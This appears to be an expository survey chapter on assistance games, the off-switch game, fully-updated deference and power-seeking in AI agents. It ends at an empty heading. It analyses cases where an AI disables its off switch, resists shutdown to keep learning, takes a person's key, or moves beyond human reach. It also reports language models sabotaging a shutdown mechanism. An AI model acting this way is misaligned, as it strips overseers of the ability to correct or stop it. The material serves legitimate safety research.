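*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures whether agents ask about the facts that matter to a plan. In its 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, a human operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. An optimisation program identifies which of those facts would change the best plan, and the tasks include similarly worded facts that would not. With facts missing, the first plans of four frontier models were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact from the start. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions only weakly tracked the value of information. Real people were also less helpful than the simulated users that such tests often use. After an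 incorrect plan, 43% of real people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an uncalibrated simulated user.

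## Deferring to a human as keeping an option open

The robot with the shredder gained 4.4 by waiting until it learned whether the owner wanted the papers. In that example, the answer arrived on its own, but in practice it has to come from the owner, who may prefer to stop the robot instead of explaining. Researchers study this situation with assistance games, which treat the human as a second decision-maker. They use the best-known of these games to analyze when a robot would let a human switch it off.

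### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) define the game by extending an MDP with a set Θ of possible goals and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both players' actions and the true goal θ. At each step the human acts, then the robot sees the action, updates its belief about θ, and acts. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

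The goal is a hidden state here, as in the POMDP version of reward uncertainty, but the evidence about it now comes from someone who may know that the robot is watching and can choose actions partly to teach it. For example, an owner who drops one letter into the recycling while looking at the robot is probably trying to show it what to do with letters.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed this as a general way to design AI systems. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, list Russell's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

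### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three moves:

- **Act.** The robot carries out the plan without giving the human a chance to intervene, for instance by disabling its off switch. Both players get U.
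- **Switch itself off.** Both players get 0.
- **Wait.** The robot announces the plan. The human either allows it, and both get U, or presses the off switch, and both get 0.

A rational human allows the plan if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without waiting, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

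Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, then max(U, 0) sometimes exceeds U and sometimes exceeds 0, so Δ is strictly positive.

This is the formula Fisher and Hanemann used for the planner with wild land, with preservation worth 0 and development worth U. By waiting, the robot keeps the option of not acting open until someone who knows the answer chooses. If the plan looks good on average, Δ equals the expected loss that the human can prevent. In the bin example that is 0.2 × 30 = 6, the same as the value of an immediate answer. Asking carries no penalty in the off-switch game, but with the delay from the original example, the gain falls to 4.4.

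In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example Russell uses to illustrate the result. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the incentive to defer is 18 − 10 = 8.

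The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the plan looks more clearly good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this for a robot whose belief about the plan's value is normally distributed. If the belief has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the incentive is about 0.4σ. It falls to about 0.08σ when the mean is one standard deviation above 0, and to less than 0.01σ at two. A robot that is nearly sure of its plan still has a reason to defer to a perfectly rational human, but even a slight inconvenience in asking would outweigh it.

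### A human who makes mistakes

The result depends on a link between the human's decision and the plan's value. Suppose the robot instead treats the human as part of the environment, allowing the plan with a fixed probability p whether or not it is good. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which can't exceed max(E[U], 0). If Rob thinks Alice approves 60% of proposals at random, waiting is worth 6 and booking at once is worth 10. Someone reaching for the off switch may stop the plan, but this gives the robot no information about the plan's value. Waiting therefore has no option value, even though the robot is as uncertain as before.

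Real people fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a noisily rational human, who allows the plan with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

If β is close to 0, this human almost never makes a mistake. As β grows, the human becomes less reliable, first in decisions where little is at stake, and eventually chooses almost at random. The table applies the formula to the bin example, where acting at once is worth 2 and asking carries no penalty.

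| Human | Allows binning when it is good | Allows binning when it is bad | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| β = 10 | 73% | 5% | 5.6 |
| β = 100 | 52% | 43% | 1.6 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The robot should defer to the person in the second row but not to the one in the third. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

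Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the value of the plan, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. The other term is what it gains because the human is more likely to approve better plans. A robot with no uncertainty has σ² = 0 and gains nothing from asking, so it defers only if the human never makes a mistake. Refusing to defer can be right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

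A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption of a normal distribution. Let G be the average of max(U, 0), the expected gain from plans that turn out to be good, and L the average of max(−U, 0), the expected loss from those that turn out to be bad. Acting at once is worth G − L. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, regardless of how much is at stake, waiting is worth G(1 − e) − Le. For a plan that looks good on average, the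 robot should therefore wait only if

e < L / (G + L).

The last row of the next table is a second hotel case, from Neth, in which Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90.

| Case | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| Hotel, −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel, −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

### Learning preferences from choices

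These calculations assume the robot already has a belief about U. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study a robot that has to learn this belief from data. The human first sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of options. The robot fits a statistical model to these choices and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing.

They confirm the earlier results and find that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to an imperfect human. This matters in practice for systems that, like an ordinary neural network, learn a single best estimate of what people want. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that used only the best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty did defer, and even a rough approximation of it gave results close to those of the most accurate method. If messages reduce the human's reward, a robot with no uncertainty does not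 defer even to a perfectly rational human, because asking would lower that reward and teach the robot nothing.

People sometimes can't rank two options. An owner may want both to clear a desk and to keep old letters, without a settled view of which matters more. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes how a person whom the robot forces to choose in such a case may pick at random and choose differently the next time. The robot treats this inconsistency as error, so it has less reason to defer, even though the person has made no mistake about either option. The paper proposes letting people answer that they can't choose, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. This matters for language models because they are commonly trained on people's choices between two answers,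 and the person usually has to pick one.

### Learning and deferring are different things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to a general theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good published a well-known version in 1967. Suppose an agent is about to find out which of several mutually exclusive statements E is true, and will then choose an action f from the same set as before. Learning first is worth

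Σ P(E) max over f of E[f | E],

and choosing now is worth

max over f of Σ P(E) E[f | E].

The value of learning first is at least as large as the value of choosing now, because the agent could always choose the same f after every E and do just as well. So free information never makes the agent worse off on average.

Neth has two objections to using this theorem as a guarantee that AI agents will let people switch them off. The first is that an agent may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The worst-case planner that met unfamiliar ground would not accept any loss to ask about it. Neth points out that some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes would refuse even free information, because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable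 in general, and a sufficiently advanced agent may realise that its own updating could go wrong. Neth argues that any chance of faulty updating, however small, creates some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

Neth considers it reasonable to reply that nobody has to build agents with unusual attitudes to risk, but notes that many people have such attitudes and may want a machine acting for them to share them. The point about faulty updating is harder to avoid because it applies to any physical machine. However, it shows only that such situations exist, without showing that they are common.

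The other objection applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's conditions. In the second hotel case, Rob expects 40 from booking at once and 40.5 from deferring. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time, perhaps because the line is bad or she isn't honest with herself about what she wants. Deferring is then worth about 39.7, and Rob should book without asking.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent makes its own decision after learning. When Rob defers, it gives up that choice and lets Alice's answer stand. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening. After a refusal, it would still value the booking at about 2.8 on average, because a refusal from someone who almost certainly wants the hotel has a fair chance of being a mistake. Rob would therefore book whatever Alice said, with an expected value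 of 40. A robot that values information will always listen to people, but it may still act against their answers.

Given Rob's beliefs, ignoring the refusal is rational, and if those beliefs are accurate, it also serves Alice best on average. Neth worries about inaccurate beliefs. Designers were drawn to reward uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and it is presumably just as hard to write down the right prior belief about people's preferences. The robot defers to a perfectly reliable human under any prior, but if the human can make mistakes, a badly chosen prior can make the robot overrule people it should obey.

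The size of the possible loss also matters. The robot in the second hotel case ignores Alice even when her error rate is low because it assigns no probability to a booking worse than −10. If the bad cases still had a probability of 10% but lost 100 on average instead of 5, the robot would defer until her error rate reached about 20%. The robot is therefore most likely to go ahead without permission when it has overlooked a serious harm or thinks it almost impossible. Neth's high-stakes example, borrowed from Russell, is a robot confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange.

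### When the robot has learned all it can

A robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that reward uncertainty therefore can't make an AI accept shutdown in the long run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), this is how Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies to Russell's group at Berkeley.

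Suppose an AI has narrowed its goal down to two equally likely possibilities, and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. A compromise between the two goals would score 4 under either. If the AI shuts down, the humans, who know which goal is right, will carry on without it and score 6, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI is more capable than the humans, and could score 10 if it knew the right goal. A better plan, then, is to avoid being shut down, study the humans until it knows what they want, and pursue that goal by itself. The prospect of learning gives this AI a reason to resist shutdown, whereas it gave the robot in the off-switch game a reason to wait.

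The two results differ because the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only evidence about U in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, and note that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to go ahead. Waiting for permission keeps the human's choice open, but a robot that is shut down for good loses the option to act later on better information.

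Arbital explains why designers can't block this plan by making the goal impossible to learn from observation. The AI defers only if it believes that what humans do is closely linked to the true goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If nothing it could observe depends on the goal, the uncertainty averages out, and the AI acts as if it had a fixed goal from the start.

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that the resistance is harmful only if the AI is wrong. If the humans' real values are among the goals it considers possible, and it weighs the evidence correctly, the AI is probably right that staying on will serve those values better. The danger arises if it initially gave the real values a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, so the AI will confidently settle on other values. On this view, the problem is a misspecified prior and has little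 to do with deference.

This reply seems right about where the failure comes from, but accepting it means granting the critics' main point. People value an off switch as insurance against mistakes in the objective they gave the machine. If the switch is safe only when the machine's learning procedure would reach the right answer with unlimited evidence, then designers still have to find such a procedure, which is the hardest part of the job. Neither a uniform prior over two or three candidate goals nor a procedure that treats people's errors as their preferences is adequate.

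Before that limit, reward uncertainty can still give an AI an incentive to accept correction, provided it has much left to learn from people and can learn it only with their cooperation. How long the incentive lasts depends on how quickly the AI can learn and whether it foresees that its learning will end. Arbital argues that a sufficiently advanced AI will foresee this, and will behave from the start as it would once it had finished learning.

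A designer could instead make obedience to a shutdown instruction independent of option value. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it. The robot then shuts down when told to, however sure it is of its plan. They motivate this with an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of tasks. The robot still has to learn that the instruction has this priority, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is hard to learn from preference data.

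### When the human knows facts that the robot doesn't

So far the robot has deferred because it doesn't know what the human wants. The same result holds when it is uncertain about the world instead, because the proof used only the robot's uncertainty about U and the human's knowledge of whether U is positive. If the robot in the bin example is unsure only whether the bin feeds a shredder, and the owner knows, the robot should announce its plan and wait, and its incentive to do so is again 6.

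Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may need an off switch, because it may lack some key fact and choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. World-model uncertainty can therefore also give a robot reason to defer, and a robot that lets people stop it isn't necessarily unsure of its goal. But this reason is less secure than reward uncertainty, because a robot can often check a fact by itself and then no longer needs the human.

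The robot may also know facts that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study the case where each player sees only part of the situation. In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

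| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code immediately and waits only when it has the new code. Running the old code gains 1 on average, because it earns 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. If the assistant waited, the human would stop the old code on version 1.0, the only version where it works. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant bypass the human half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

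Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always deferring if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these cases, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always defer if the human can see only the first digit. If the human can see the full version number, the assistant should run one of its two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The extra detail lets the human make a finer decision about the other type, but only if the assistant asks about that type alone, so that being asked tells the human which type it has.

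Letting the players exchange a limited number of messages can also reduce deference. But if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, it can go back to always deferring. In the file example, that would raise the average payoff to 2, because the human would know both facts and could run the code only when they matched. These results assume that asking does not lower the payoff, that the game lasts one step, and that the human is rational. They suggest that deference is a poor measure of how well an assistant serves someone, because an assistant that always waits can be worse for the human than one that sometimes acts alone.

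### Working out how to assist

An assistance game is hard to solve because the machine has to plan over every belief it might hold, and the human may be choosing actions to teach the machine. Garber and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard even in their one-step game. In several recent papers, researchers look for methods that work despite this difficulty.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports experiments on a benchmark based on the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told what it is. There are more than 10^400 possible structures, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. The algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, and predicts the person's goals and actions separately from choosing what to do. In a study with people, the assistant significantly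 reduced the number of actions participants had to take. Participants rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find a class of games that the players can solve in one step. Their example also shows that a robot can be uncertain about the goal and still be impossible to correct. In it, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2.

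If the person places a block on top, the robot concludes that they want the other shape, and finishes it. If the person places a block at the side, the robot reasons that this move is certain under the first shape and has a one-half probability under the second. Its belief in the first shape rises only to 0.33, so it puts the last block on top and again builds the wrong shape. Nothing the person does can change the outcome whenever the robot's starting probability for the first shape is below one third.

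The robot's mistake is to interpret the person as someone working alone. A person who wanted the mixed shape and knew the robot was watching would place the block on top, because that removes all doubt. A robot that takes this into account treats a block at the side as a clear signal for the first shape, and infers that shape correctly from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out. In the class of games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify, the players can always signal this way without giving up any reward, and the time needed to find the solution grows only in proportion to the product of the number of goals and each player's number of actions. The method depends on people behaving as the robot expects.

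*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who must learn to cooperate over many rounds. In each round the human has a new private goal and acts, the assistant responds after seeing only the action, and both then see their shared reward. This is difficult because there are so many possible pairs of policies, about 30 billion even with just 10 goals and 5 actions for each player.

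They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for this problem. Over time, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantee requires that the sequence of goals doesn't depend on what the players do, and that the assistant sees the reward after each round, so it learns from results as well as from the human. This works for repeated choices, but a robot deciding whether to shred the only copy of a document would see the reward too late.

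## What an agent should do when its goal will be revealed later

In the off-switch game, a robot decides whether to consult a human. In other cases, the human will eventually state the goal whatever the robot does, so the robot only has to choose how to act until then. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies this case and works out how much reward the robot should give up to keep its options open.

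### The delayed specification game

A delayed specification game is an assistance game in which the human's only actions at each step are to stay silent or to state the whole reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. Both players see the current state. The time t of the human's message is random and doesn't depend on anything that has happened in the game. Until the message arrives, the agent gets no evidence about its goal.

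Turner and colleagues give two everyday examples. An Uber driver without a passenger doesn't know the next route, but can wait somewhere close to many likely customers. The staff of an empty restaurant don't know what the first customer will order, but they can prepare for a range of likely orders.

Once the agent knows the reward function, it faces an ordinary MDP and should follow the best policy for that function. The remaining problem is to find the best "prefix policy", which governs the agent's behaviour before it learns the reward function.

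That requires a measure of how well placed the agent is to pursue whatever goal it hears. The attainable utility of a reward function R from state s, written V*_R(s), is the best return the agent could get for R if it started from s. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average this over a distribution of reward functions and define

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ].

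Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current step, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. If it can instead settle in either of two states, its POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

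Theorem 2.7 in the 2022 paper gives the expected return of any prefix policy, on the same per-step scale, as

(1 − γ) E[ Σ γ^i R̄(s_i) ] + E[ γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t) ],

where the sum runs from step 0 to step t, and R̄ is the mean reward. The first term covers the steps before the message and the second covers those after it. The formula therefore joins the two cases from the earlier discussion of reward uncertainty, an agent that never learns its goal and an agent that learns it before choosing a policy.

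The factor γ^(t+1) shrinks the later the message arrives. In the limit, the agent's best policy is to maximise the mean reward, as if it had no doubt about its goal. If the message arrives at step 0, the agent never uses its prefix policy. Turner and colleagues also identify cases where only one half of the formula matters. If every state has the same mean reward, the agent should consider only POWER, and if every state has the same POWER, it should consider only the mean reward. An agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future should also consider only POWER, because a finite delay doesn't change that average.

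### A constant chance of learning the goal

The theorem holds for any distribution of t, but the best prefix policy may depend on how much time has passed. The problem is simpler if the human has the same chance p of stating the goal at every step. The expected remaining wait is then 1/p steps, however long the agent has already waited. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption for a designer who knows only the average wait, because it adds the least further information of any distribution with that average.

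Theorem 2.9 shows that the agent can then find its best prefix policy by solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*_R(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. With probability p the message arrives, and the agent's position is worth whatever it can now attain. Otherwise the agent collects the mean reward and continues. The discount factor is smaller than γ because the prefix policy continues only if no message arrives.

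This simplifies the problem greatly, because solving a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general, while MDPs can be solved efficiently. The agent still has to calculate its attainable utility for every reward function it thinks possible, or for a sample of them.

### Waiting at the hub

Suppose an agent stands in a hub with doors to two rooms, B and C. The hub gives no reward, and the agent can never leave a room once it enters. The goal is B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in the goal room and 0 in the other. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

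The right room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. From the hub, the agent can reach either room one step later, so its attainable utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9 whichever goal is true. In room B, its attainable utility is 10 if the goal is B and 0 if the goal is C, which averages 7 given a 70% chance that the goal is B.

| Location | Mean reward per step | Expected attainable utility | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
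| Hub | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |

C is worse than B in every column, so before the message the agent has to choose only between the hub and B. Theorem 2.9 gives a reward of 9p for each step in the hub and 0.7(1 − p) + 7p for each step in B. Since the agent can stay in either place for as long as it likes, it should wait in the hub if

9p > 0.7(1 − p) + 7p,

which simplifies to 2.7p > 0.7, or p > 7/27, about 0.26. Another way to see this is to compare the agent's position in the hub with its position in B one step from now. If the message arrives, the agent in the hub is better off by 9 − 7 = 2. If it doesn't, the agent in the hub has missed a mean reward of 0.7.

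We can check the threshold against the returns in the original game. If the agent enters B now, its expected return is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, no matter when the message arrives. If it waits, its expected return is 8.1p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

| Chance of a message per step | Average wait in steps | Return from waiting | Return from entering B now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
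| 0.26 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

The hub has the highest POWER in every row, but the agent should stay there only if the message is likely to come soon. At p = 0.5, the net gain from waiting is about 1.1. At p = 0.1, the agent would lose 2 by waiting, so the option has no net value even though the agent is just as uncertain about its goal. A more patient agent should wait even at lower values of p. With a discount factor of 0.99, it should wait if p is above 0.024, which corresponds to an average wait of up to about 42 steps.

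Attainable utility also differs from option value. An agent in B has an expected attainable utility of 7 but nothing left to decide, so it gains nothing from learning its goal. An agent in the hub has an expected attainable utility of 9, but it could get 6.3 without learning anything. Learning its goal immediately adds only the remaining 2.7, which is the value of information about the reward.

### Rewarding an agent for future tasks

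Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had earlier reached a similar formula from a different starting point in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it can't later put flowers in the vase.

Their agent receives the reward for its current task plus an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do other tasks. At each step, it simulates the possibility that the current task ends, with probability 1 − γ, and a new one begins from the present state. The new task is to reach a goal state that the algorithm picks at random, with every state equally likely. Reaching it pays 1, so if the agent needs N steps to get there, the task is worth γ^N. The auxiliary reward in state s is

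β (1 − γ) Σ F(i) V*_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability of task i and V*_i(s) is the agent's attainable utility for it. The factor 1 − γ drops out when the current task is over. The number β sets the importance of future tasks, and in the experiments Krakovna and colleagues used the largest β that still let the agent do its current task.

Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9, with p = 1 − γ and a uniform distribution over goal states. The current task's reward replaces the mean reward, and the designer chooses β freely, whereas in the theorem p fixes the balance. The uncertainty also differs slightly, because Krakovna's agent knows its current task but is unsure of its next one, while the agent in the delayed specification game is unsure of a single goal that counts from the start. In both cases, an agent that can't learn anything before the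 message has the same reason to keep its options open.

A simpler auxiliary reward depends only on whether the agent can return to its starting state. This is a future-task reward with a single possible task, and it fails when the current task requires an irreversible action. For example, an agent making an omelette loses the whole auxiliary reward when it breaks the first egg, so the reward no longer discourages other irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

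Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent must push a box out of the way and can either trap it in a corner or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. In a third, the agent may trap two boxes while collecting two coins, which disappear once collected. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode. The last column is for a fourth world, a sushi restaurant where the agent may interfere with a customer's meal.

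| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Coins | Interference with sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Future tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are for agents that calculated attainable utility exactly. A neural-network approximation that could handle larger problems was less reliable. With a baseline, it still broke the vase in 12% of episodes and trapped an average of about half a box per episode in the coin world.

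### Why the reward needs a baseline

In the sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it. After that, the agent can't complete any future task that involves the sushi. An agent with the plain future-task reward therefore takes the dish off the belt, although this has nothing to do with its current task.

Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive by setting the current task's reward to zero. With no task, the agent should follow a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If another policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

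The paper's simplest example has two states. By default the world moves from the initial state to a later state and can't return, but the agent can prevent the move. The agent gains by preventing it if F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that a future task will require the initial state and the later state. With γ = 0.9, the agent will interfere unless the later state is at least ten times as likely to be the goal. An agent stays in the hub for the same reason, but here it also keeps everyone else in the initial state.

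Theorem 2.9's reward has the same fault if the designer uses a uniform distribution over goal states, because it penalizes the agent's plan for any lost option, even if someone else caused the loss. A distribution in which most reward functions gave a high score to the customer having eaten would reduce the problem, because the agent would then have a reason to leave the dish alone. The baseline therefore partly makes up for a goal distribution that doesn't reflect what people want.

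The algorithm applies the baseline by simulating a second agent that starts in the same initial state and follows the baseline policy for the same number of steps. It then gives both agents each future task, and the real agent receives auxiliary reward only when both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, the reward for a task is the smaller of the two agents' attainable utilities. The real agent gets no auxiliary reward for saving the sushi, because the simulated agent has let the customer eat it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic worlds no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy.

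Chance events complicate the comparison. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases, but it should not break the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it has to know what would have happened on this particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to find this out except in a simulation.

The designer also has to decide when the simulated agent starts. Suppose a robot leaves a house through a door, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the simulation restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes the default outcome as soon as the door is open, and the robot has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the simulation from the beginning. But then an agent that has earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase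 back so that the world matches the simulation. To avoid this, they suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue.

### What the designer has to supply

The delayed specification game takes the goal distribution as given, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to specify. In the hub example, let q be the probability that the goal is B. For q of at least a half, the agent should wait if

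p > q / (9(1 − q)).

With q = 0.5 the threshold is 0.11, and with q = 0.8 it is 0.44. With q = 0.9 the agent should never wait, because even a message at the next step would only match the 8.1 it expects from entering B now. Suppose the designer assumes even odds when q is really 0.9, and p is 0.2. The mistaken prior makes the agent wait, and it gets 5.8 on average instead of 8.1.

A uniform distribution over states still involves a choice, because the modeller decides how to divide the world into states. If the model represents B as one state and C as nine squares, the agent will treat C as nine times as likely to contain its goal. POWER is just as sensitive to the choice of distribution. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* points out that a distribution concentrated on a reward for being in a dead end gives that dead end the highest possible POWER.

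The game also assumes that the agent can't make the message arrive sooner. With p = 0.1, the agent enters B and expects 6.3. If it could press a call button that raised p to 0.5, it would expect 7.4 from waiting, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.1 to press the button. An agent that plans with a fixed p of 0.1 would ignore the button and enter B.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can't stop the message. Turner and colleagues note that an agent that goes too far away may be unreachable by anyone trying to correct it. Suppose there is a second hub outside radio range, with doors to the same two rooms and a reward of 0.01 per step. If p is above the threshold, an agent that maximises R′ will move there and wait, because R′ includes the value of being able to reach either room even if no one can tell the agent which one to enter. No message comes, and the agent gets a total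 of less than 0.1 instead of the 6.3 it could have expected in B. A modeller could make the chance of a message depend on the agent's location, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Keeping options open by taking power

Turner and colleagues also raise a more serious objection to their own result. In a world the agent shares with people, maximising its own POWER may be a bad idea, because the agent may prevent people from correcting it.

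The objection builds on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which proves that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The proof relies on symmetry. If the states the agent can reach by going right include a copy of everything it can reach by going left, then each reward function that makes left optimal has a counterpart that makes right optimal, and some other reward functions also make right optimal. An agent that has been shut down usually has only one possible future, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. These results apply to optimal policies, and the paper leaves learned policies to future work.

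The reward in Theorem 2.9 gives an agent this tendency directly, because it increases with attainable utility. Suppose a person in the hub holds a key that opens both rooms from the inside. With the key, an agent in B could get to C in two steps, by way of the hub. Its attainable utility would be 10 if the goal is B and 8.1 if it is C, or about 9.4 on average. Taking the key therefore raises the agent's average attainable utility in B by about 2.4, and the formula subtracts nothing for the person who now can't leave a room. Even if the goal distribution includes reward functions that require the person to have the key, the agent loses little attainable utility by keeping it for now, because it can still satisfy those functions by returning the key later.

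Within the game, this behaviour is harmless if the goal distribution is right, because the message always contains the true goal, the agent always obeys it, and an agent with more power will serve that goal better. It becomes dangerous when the goal distribution gives too little weight to what other people lose, or when the correction is something other than a message about the goal, such as shutdown. The agent has no reason to block a message that increases what it can achieve, but an agent that values its ability to pursue goals has a reason to resist shutdown, which removes that ability for almost any goal.

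Krakovna's baseline limits the incentive to gather power, because the agent earns nothing for being able to do more than it could by default. Some incentive remains, because if the agent's current task takes it into B, it loses the ability to reach C and can recover that ability by taking the person's key. The proof about interference covers only an agent with no current task.

### Counting other people's abilities

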